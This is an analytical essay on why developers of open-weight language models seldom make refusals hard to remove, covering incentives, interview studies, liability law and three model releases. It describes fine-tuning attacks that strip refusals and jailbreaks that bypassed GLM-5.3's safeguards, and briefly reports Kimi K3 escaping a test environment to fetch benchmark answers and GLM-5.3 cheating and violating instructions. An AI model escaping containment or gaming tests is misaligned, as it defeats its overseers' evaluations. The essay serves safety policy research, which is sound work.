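The disagreement is partly about facts that are hard to establish. The tool's developer claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, but people run these models on their own computers, where nobody can count the uses. Harm is hard to measure for the same reason. NPR cites one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. That shows such people are interested, but not how often they use these models or whether the answers were any good.

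Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models represent refusal, calls for something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no limits, according to 何. A security firm could use a version that discusses exploits freely but still refuses to help with biological weapons. GLM-5.2 is a rough example because its refusals are narrow. A host could offer such a model to verified customers, but on a public hub its remaining refusals would be as easy to remove as any other model's.

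## Incentives of researchers, developers and hosts

Making refusals harder to remove takes work, and researchers, developers and hosts each have reasons to leave that work to someone else. Poor incentives are probably the hardest of the five explanations to test, because companies rarely say why they didn't adopt a defense. The evidence comes mainly from publication counts, interviews with people who build AI products, and laws.

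### Attack papers and defense papers

If researchers gain more from attacking models than from protecting them, developers may have too few good defenses to choose from. Zhang (2026) supports this argument in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* by counting papers. Zhang took 16 systematizations of knowledge (reviews that organize the research on a security topic) and classified the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

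The last row of the table is what remains of those totals after subtracting the first two.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |

The four leading security conferences all published more attack papers than defense papers, with attack-to-defense ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. The ratios were even higher at computer vision conferences, reaching 17 at ECCV. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which publish much of the research on training language models, had more defense papers than attack papers, with ratios of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95. This weakens the claim that a shortage of defense papers is holding adoption back.

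The overall ratio also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review of black-box attacks, which work without access to a model's internals, cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. Without that review, the ratio falls to 1.10. Another review, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, and excluding only that one raises the ratio to 1.92. Since 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defenses, the imbalance is probably real, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of its size.

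Zhang also examined 21 other surveys, and the four on language models cite between 0.81 and 5.13 attack papers per defense paper. Zhang acknowledges that these ratios reflect what the reviewers chose to cite and don't directly measure the field's output.

In Zhang's account, a researcher can publish an attack after breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. A defense is expected to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the model less useful, and someone may still break it later. Each new model also gives attackers another target for a possible paper.

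If reviewers consistently held defenses to such a high standard, Nasr and colleagues would have had more trouble breaking the twelve in the retests described earlier. Reviewers probably see good results against known attacks and can't run new ones themselves. A research group that attacks its own defense harder gets worse results and may have more trouble publishing, so the incentive to test gently could be as damaging as the incentive to work on attacks.

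Research on tamper resistance carries high risk for limited reward. Testing released models can also carry legal risk. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection for good-faith safety research, and some put legal or technical obstacles in its way.

### Turning papers into usable systems

Zhang considers the objection that the field needs to put existing defenses into use more than it needs new papers. On this view, researchers have already proposed plenty of defenses, but organizations can't easily use them because they may slow a system down, require new hardware or disrupt existing work, and another paper would fix none of these problems. Some useful defenses may also exist inside companies that never publish them.

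Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas but replies that translation alone is not enough. When companies keep their defenses private, outsiders can't examine or build on them, so the field never develops a shared understanding of what works. Zhang therefore treats poor translation as another reason to reward public defense research, and would also support deployment engineering, benchmark maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn.

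This is a good argument for public research, but it doesn't show that more papers would lead to more adoption. For open-weight models, the evidence better supports the translation objection. TAR's code is public, for example, but a developer would still have to port it to a current model. Zhang leaves open how to reward such work. Conferences could accept papers that apply an existing defense to a current model and report what went wrong.

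### Why companies left earlier models undefended

The most detailed study of why practitioners don't use published defenses is about older kinds of machine learning. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists, engineers and other practitioners about adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that fool a model, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it.

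The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. They didn't mention security in the recruitment material, because that could have attracted people who already cared about it. Participants lived on five continents and had between one and 14 years of experience. Their projects included sales forecasting, property valuation and document summaries. The interviewers first asked about participants' education and everyday work, then about security in general. Next they asked what participants knew about adversarial machine learning. They then defined the term and discussed what stood in the way of defenses. Two researchers independently coded each transcript in the first round of analysis, and the team stopped recruiting when interviews produced no new themes.

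In a study by Mink and colleagues, nearly half of the participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defense against it. The researchers group the reasons into three stages: learning about the attacks, judging the risk, and putting a defense in place.

Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, which almost never included these attacks. Company security courses covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Research papers were the main technical source, but several participants found them hard to understand or apply. One guessed that only about one in ten practitioners could read them.

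Without that knowledge, participants had trouble judging their own risk. Only one had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. An attacker may need only a public interface to fool a model, but one participant whose company offered its models through such an interface believed an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems.

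Even participants who liked the idea of a defense faced obstacles at work. At most companies, nobody was responsible for protecting the model, and several participants assumed that the security team, a web developer or the company's owner would deal with it. Deadlines left little time for the work. One participant estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another thought a bank would refuse to give up any accuracy because errors would cost it money. No participant knew of a ready-made tool, though several said they would look for one in the software libraries or cloud services they already used.

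Mink et al. also summarize three earlier studies. Kumar et al. (2020) interviewed security and machine learning leaders and found that most of their organizations lacked tools to protect their models. Bieringer et al. (2022) found that only some practitioners mentioned defenses specific to machine learning, and that some saw attacks as someone else's responsibility. Grosse et al. surveyed practitioners and found that their prior knowledge of machine learning security affected how concerned they were about attacks.

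These findings apply better to companies that build products on open-weight models than to the companies that train them. Lack of awareness can't explain why DeepSeek or OpenAI leaves out a defense, since DeepSeek tests its models on academic safety benchmarks and OpenAI has run its own fine-tuning attacks. The attacks Mink and colleagues discussed also often harm the company that owns the model, for example through a bad forecast or leaked data. When someone jailbreaks a language model to plan a crime, the victim is usually someone other than the company, so the company has less reason to pay for protection.

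The lack of ready-made tools is probably more relevant here. Companion classifiers, which now come close to what these practitioners wanted, are among the few defenses that have spread widely. According to more recent interviews, time pressure and unclear responsibility also remain common.

### Interviews about newer AI systems

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build software on pre-trained models and surveyed another 86. In the survey, 87% rated the risk of malicious use as very or extremely important to address. The interviewees' practices were less consistent. Fourteen of the 16 tested for failures, but only seven filtered inputs or outputs, and only five described looking into a model's robustness or ethical problems before using it. Half relied on other companies to take precautions.

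Survey respondents also rated eleven obstacles on a five-point scale. A shortage of staff and poor documentation scored highest, at 4.26 each, while the tradeoff between performance and preventing failures scored lowest, at 3.72. This suggests that these developers see lost performance as less of an obstacle than a lack of staff and information. The evidence is fairly weak because all the scores were high and the questions covered failures such as biased output as well as attacks.

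Smaller teams may have even less reason to worry about attacks. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The developers paid attention to harmful content and false answers, which users notice, but had little awareness of prompt injection and other attacks. They tended to put features first and saw security as largely unnecessary while a product had few users.

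Thirteen of the 28 developers made their own safeguards, and many said they did not know about existing tools because they lacked security training. Six added no protective controls on their servers because they assumed that reputable services were already secure. However, developers also complained that platforms used sign-up agreements to pass most of the liability to them, so a developer may be relying on a provider that has already disclaimed responsibility.

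People with security expertise don't necessarily adopt the measures they suggest. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. Nearly all mentioned retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant documents before answering, as a way to reduce invented answers, but only one reported using it. Participants also proposed fine-tuning models for security work, but none had done it. Almost all thought an organization could easily reduce the risk of data leaks by running models on its own machines, yet 19 used commercial cloud services.

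None of these safeguards is a jailbreak defense, so the study doesn't measure how often security teams use jailbreak defenses, but the same reasons could easily apply. Participants said they lacked the data, resources or expertise for fine-tuning, and one saw ready-made products as the only realistic option. Many also felt competitive pressure to adopt language models quickly, despite doubting their reliability.

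None of these studies focused on the staff who decide how to train an open-weight model or which safeguards a hosting provider should use. To understand those decisions, we have to compare what the companies would pay with what they would gain.

### When one company pays and others benefit

A developer pays the full cost of adding a defense, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, such as potential victims of a cyberattack. Casper and colleagues describe the science of managing open-weight risks as a collective good for similar reasons. Users can also remove the defense, which reduces the developer's return on its spending.

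A developer could reject a worthwhile defense because others can remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that a defense costs the developer 3 units. If nobody could remove it, it would bring the developer 10 units, through better sales and fewer embarrassing incidents, and everyone else 40. If fine-tuning and uncensored copies destroy 80% of both benefits, the developer gets 2 units and everyone else gets 8. The total benefit of 10 units still exceeds the cost, but the developer would lose 1 unit by adopting the defense.

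| | Nobody removes the defense | 80% of the benefit is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the developer | 10 | 2 |
| Cost to the developer | 3 | 3 |
| Developer's net result | +7 | −1 |
| Benefit to everyone else | 40 | 8 |
| Net result for everyone, including the developer | +47 | +7 |

The developer would receive 2 units for a cost of 3, so it declines. Everyone else misses out on 8.

More generally, if b is the developer's benefit before removal, r the share lost and c the cost, the developer gains from adopting the defense only when

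(1 − r) × b > c

With these numbers, the developer adopts the defense only if r is below 70%. Counting everyone's benefits, the defense is worth its cost as long as r is below 94%. If r is between 70% and 94%, the developer turns down a defense that would be good for society as a whole.

If removal destroys more than 94% of the defense's benefit, declining to adopt it is the right choice for everyone. At 95%, for example, only 2.5 of the original 50 units would remain, less than the cost of 3. Current tamper-resistant methods could easily be above that threshold, given their results in the retests. Better incentives would then lead developers to spend money on defenses that aren't worth their cost.

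The example also assumes that removal destroys the same share of the developer's benefit as of everyone else's. That is unlikely for refusal training, because the developer benefits mainly from ordinary users who never try to remove it. If the developer lost only 20% of its benefit, it would keep 8 units and adopt the defense, even if the rest of society still lost 80%. Tamper resistance matters only when someone changes the model, so its benefit to the developer may be much smaller than 10 units even before any removal, and it can annoy paying customers who want to fine-tune. These differences would explain why developers commonly use refusal training but not tamper resistance, without assuming that they are careless.

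A hosting provider's customers can't remove a classifier that runs on its machines, so the host loses nothing to removal. With the other figures unchanged, it would gain 7 units and adopt the classifier. The risk of removal therefore can't explain why DeepSeek leaves its safety review off for API customers unless they turn it on, or why Prime Intellect's notice didn't mention a classifier.

Hosts probably gain too little from running a classifier. Customers who want fewer restrictions can switch to another host or download the model, and legitimate customers may leave after too many false alarms. If a classifier is worth 2 units to the host and costs 3, the host will decline to run it, even though nobody could remove it. The classifier also benefits everyone else less if misusers move to another service.

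### Reputation, customers and liability

A developer's reputation could make up for some of these missing incentives, but only if people can see how robust its models are. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit the company to public disclosure. They add that outsiders can't verify whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework works. Popularity also seems to provide little pressure, since Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's downloads and the safety content of its model card.

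Concern for their reputation probably gives developers more reason to train models to refuse harmful requests than to make those refusals hard to remove, because anyone can type a harmful request and post the answer. If someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, the public may blame that person more than the developer. This could be changing for the most capable models, as pressure over cyber misuse has made some developers more cautious about releasing them.

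Business customers are willing to buy some kinds of protection. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) found that vendors had launched nine proprietary security products for language models in two years. Nearly all the tools it compared prioritized prompt injection, leaks of personal information and jailbreaks. The launches show that vendors expect demand, but not how much customers spend. The study also found limited documentation and access, which would make it hard for customers to tell which products work.

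This market does little to reward developers for making their weights more robust. Customers buy add-ons that protect their own service, and they can buy them from a company other than the model's developer. One developer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues looked at price first, then preferred large companies with clear promises about data use. Several participants in the study by Mink and colleagues thought their clients wouldn't know or care about adversarial attacks. Customer demand therefore helps explain the spread of classifiers but gives developers little reason to adopt tamper resistance.

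Liability could have a more direct effect. In the example above, the defense still prevents 8 units of harm to others after accounting for removal. If the developer had to pay for one eighth of that harm, adopting the defense would save it 1 unit, enough to break even. With any larger share, it would gain by adopting. Modest liability could therefore change the decision, if a court could trace the harm to the model and would hold its developer responsible.

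*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model and that developers cannot prevent people from modifying a model they run themselves. Broad liability would therefore burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. The paper gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that proposed a duty of reasonable care against critical risks and never became law. A developer facing such a duty might keep its weights private, which would reduce the number of open-weight models without making the remaining ones more robust.

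De Gregorio suggests offering developers tax credits, grants or protection from liability if they follow good practices for safety testing, transparency and release. This would give them a reason to cooperate without requiring them to prevent every modification, but it would mainly reward them for following a process. To reward robustness, these incentives would have to depend on a measured result, such as how much money and skill it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

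### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to rewarding robustness. It applies to any model made available in the EU, including through Hugging Face, so it also covers developers in China and the United States. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most duties for general-purpose AI, unless they pose "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities or the amount of computing used in training. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

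De Gregorio considers the term "free and open-source" ambiguous. If it requires a developer to release its training data, most open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. If publishing the weights is enough, some risky models might escape scrutiny. The ambiguity matters less for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, because they lose the exemption under either reading.

The duty to reduce risk requires more than disclosure. How much it encourages robustness depends on what regulators accept as a reduction. Ordinary refusal training might be enough if they consider only the original model's behavior, but developers would have a much stronger reason to filter training data or develop better tamper resistance if regulators also consider how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

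The EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models afterwards, the Code emphasizes early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. De Gregorio, who studied a draft, argues that commitments such as protecting unreleased weights from theft do nothing about the risks after a developer publishes them.

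The American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the New York law will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

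Neither set of duties requires a model to withstand a particular amount of tampering. A published framework could help indirectly, because customers and researchers could compare it with the model's test results. But a developer may satisfy a disclosure rule by accurately describing weak safeguards, without investing in strong ones.

Incident reporting may put less pressure on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A company that runs its own model can look for misuse and may then have to report what it finds. A developer that only publishes weights can't see how people use them on their own machines, so it may never learn of an incident it would otherwise have to report.

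## Releases that adopted a costly safeguard

Despite weak incentives, some developers of open-weight models have accepted an expensive test, a lower score or a delay before publishing their weights. In 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology content out of the training data for gpt-oss, then fine-tuned the model to be harmful to see how dangerous it could become. In August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Two months later, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

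### The research on data filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the main academic evidence for filtering. The researchers built a multi-stage filter for material related to biological threats, trained language models on what remained, and tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute based on this work its estimate that filtering can be more than ten times as effective as defenses added after training. In outside tests, those defenses withstood at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a tenfold improvement would mean several thousand.

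According to Casper and colleagues, the filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. That share should shrink as models grow. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations, and a filter that spends an average of c calculations on each token takes c × D, so

filtering share = (c × D) ÷ (6 × N × D) = c ÷ (6 × N)

Filtering's share of pretraining compute doesn't depend on the amount of data, and it halves when the model doubles in size. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, size counts only those parameters. Even at 1%, filtering the data for gpt-oss-120b would have added about 21,000 chip-hours to the 2.1 million that pretraining took. The compute required is therefore a poor explanation for why so few developers filter. Developers probably worry more about losing harmless documents and the risk of a late mistake.

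As noted earlier, a filtered model can still use hazardous text in its prompt. This gap matters more now that many models search the web, because some of the documents a search adds to the prompt may contain what the filter removed.

### gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. It can't have taken these filters from *Deep Ignorance*, which came out in the same month as gpt-oss.

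To test whether filtering biology data had helped, the OpenAI team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without that filtering. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide either model's biology ability. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

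Casper and colleagues cite this result when they describe the gpt-oss filtering as ineffective. It is weaker evidence against filtering than it sounds, because it compares a model trained on half of the biology data with one trained on all of it, and half of a very large collection may be enough to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove all the hazardous documents. Wallace and colleagues also mention the more encouraging possibility that if halving the data made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. They didn't test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the changes that might have made their fine-tuned model more dangerous.

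OpenAI's other safeguard was the fine-tuning test. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, $1 million would pay for 500,000 hours on an H100 chip, about a quarter of the computing time needed to pretrain gpt-oss-120b. The attacks that broke the academic defenses in the retests used a tiny fraction of that time.

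The team first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They compared these versions with existing open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability, the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

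| Test | Result for gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four outside biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before fine-tuning, but within the margin of error; below o3 |
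| Simulated network attacks | No successes without hints, for this or any other model tested |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to browse the web. The gain from browsing is consistent with the gap O'Brien and colleagues found, since a model that can search the web depends less on what it learned in pretraining. Neither change helped gpt-oss with hacking. It had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools badly and stopped too early.

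According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b, so its release would add little to what an attacker could already download.

This mattered to the decision because OpenAI could not rely on other protections. The previous month, it had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, despite treating it as High capability in biology, presumably because it could add safeguards around the service and change them later. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had to assume that the safeguards would fail. If a model can't do serious harm even after a well-funded attacker has trained it to, the developer doesn't need its refusals to survive tampering.

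The test has weaknesses. OpenAI was assessing its own product, its specialist training sets were fairly small, and it didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models. Leaving the rivals untuned probably makes the conclusion more cautious, because fine-tuning would have made them look more dangerous and gpt-oss less exceptional. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that if each release is judged against the last, a series of models could reach a dangerous level even though each adds very little risk.

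OpenAI expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and that developers would then need new methods such as TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training. It saw this kind of training as something for later, when the models' limited capability would no longer be enough to keep them safe.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Fourteen months later, Moonshot couldn't claim that its new model was bad at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's account. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related content in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

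Moonshot did not filter new pretraining data. Its launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 learned about hacking during pretraining is presumably still in the weights. Moonshot's safeguard limits how much new hacking skill the model gains, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed the unwanted material before pretraining. Moonshot's safeguard was also much easier to adopt, because the company didn't have to repeat pretraining for a model with nearly three trillion parameters.

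The evidence for the effect is an unpublished in-house test at Moonshot, in which a model gets three attempts to turn each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores. The last column of the table is inferred from them. The smallest test that could produce a score of 90.5% has 21 tasks, and the other three scores fit that number exactly.

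| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

If the test had 21 tasks, the safeguard made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The scores would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger. Either way, the unfiltered version gained 57 percentage points over K3 and the filtered version gained 48, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase.

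The removals brought the model from just above DeepSeek's rival model to just below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is lenient because it lets the most capable open-weight model improve as fast as the closed ones do. It also has the same problem that Wallace and colleagues saw in judging each release against the last.

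Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering can limit hacking skill. Moonshot's comparison is one of the few attempts to answer that question, and it suggests that filtering late in training doesn't help much. A model that learns to find and fix bugs in large programs has probably learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

Ordinary users seem to have lost little capability. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Maier compares it with the unfiltered version only on exploits, so the effect of the removals on its coding score is unclear.

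TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. The most informative outside test so far is the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. The Institute had both models attack three new simulated networks and found that they performed about equally well. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, four months before K3.1 Pro.

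In July, the Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. It now thinks that gap has broadly held. Moonshot's safeguard therefore didn't visibly set the model back, though the gap might have been narrower without it.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks. The Institute used the model through an online service, as Moonshot had released it, so this was not a test of tampering. Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuning test of the weights since their release. Such a test would be valuable because Moonshot's safeguard was to leave out some training, and anyone with the weights can try to add it. O'Brien and colleagues' results tell us little about how hard that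 would be, since they excluded the material from the start of pretraining.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI changed when it released GLM-5.3 but left the model's hacking ability in place. It had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.AI had not intended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

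Z.AI responded by delaying the release of the weights for two weeks. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and worked on the model's safety controls. This is a form of staged release. Casper and colleagues found no documentation of staged release for any of the ten model families they audited.

The delay did Z.AI little harm. It was already selling access to GLM-5.3, so only people who wanted the weights had to wait. It also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the GLM-5.3 weights were still pending.

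The UK Institute estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, so the two-week delay would give defenders only 7% to 12% more time. It could still have been useful if Z.AI's partners had fixed important flaws in those two weeks, or if Z.AI had improved the weights before publishing them.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release and found that it could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In the test on browser flaws mentioned earlier, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had announced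 Mythos Preview about five months before its GLM-5.3 study and limited access to trusted defenders.

The success rates against GLM-5.3's safeguards come only from Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are unsafe. But others also found the model highly capable. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw it carry out multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions.

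The researcher Nathan Lambert disputes how much this matters in practice. According to Blanco, Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His observation counts against the more alarming predictions, though a month is not long and attacks are hard to trace to a particular model. The same capability also helps defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. Z.AI claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

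Nobody has tested the version of GLM-5.3 from before the delay, so the delay may have had some benefit. But if Z.AI used the two weeks to strengthen the model's refusals, they were still weak afterward.

### What made adoption possible

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Filtered pretraining data; malicious fine-tuning before release | Security material removed from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Two-week delay with access for vetted partners |
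| Related research | Data filtering; academic fine-tuning attacks | Data filtering | Staged release |
| Cost accepted | Less biology data; a large fine-tuning experiment | 9.5 points on an exploit test | Two weeks |
| Evidence offered | A detailed paper | Scores on an unpublished test | Hacking scores on two named benchmarks |
| What outsiders found | Level with o3 in biology after fine-tuning (with SecureBio) | Level with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks; no refusals | Safeguards bypassed in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests |

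None of the three developers applied a published defense unchanged. All three controlled the training of their own models, which was essential for the two that filtered data. Each developer also had the staff and computing power to run its own tests, so it didn't need a university group to adapt a method to its architecture.

Each developer was also worried about a particular hazard it could measure, either biology or hacking. This makes the decision much easier, because a developer can remove documents on one subject, compare two scores and say how the result relates to other models. Resistance to tampering has no such score yet, for the reasons that came up in the retests.

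Public pressure is clearest in Moonshot's case. CAISI and the UK Institute had found that the safeguards of its previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks on networks. In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The week before the launch of K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned chips, although leaving out security data would not address that accusation.

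The order of events fits this explanation less well for Z.AI. It had already announced the delay when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills in a post that linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. OpenAI may have tested gpt-oss because its safety framework required it to check whether a model had reached High capability.

The safeguards also did little harm to ordinary users. gpt-oss matched o4-mini on general tests, K3.1 Pro stayed close to the best closed models at coding, and Z.AI's paying customers didn't have to wait. TAR, by contrast, badly damaged one model's general ability. Developers seem willing to weaken a narrow skill or delay a release, but no developer in these cases accepted a large loss of general ability.

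These three releases were chosen because they had a safeguard, so they can't show that any of these conditions caused its adoption. To show that, we would need to know how often the same conditions were present and the developer adopted no safeguard. DeepSeek, for example, trains its own models, and V4.1-Flash did better on Moonshot's exploit test than K3.1 Pro, yet DeepSeek's account of the V4 models describes filtering the pretraining data only for quality.

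Comparing Moonshot's own releases is more promising because the company stayed the same. But the pressure on Moonshot and the model's hacking ability both grew between K3 and K3.1 Pro, and either could explain the decision. The developers also chose to publicize these cases. Companies seldom announce safeguards they considered and rejected, though those decisions would be better evidence of why adoption is rare.
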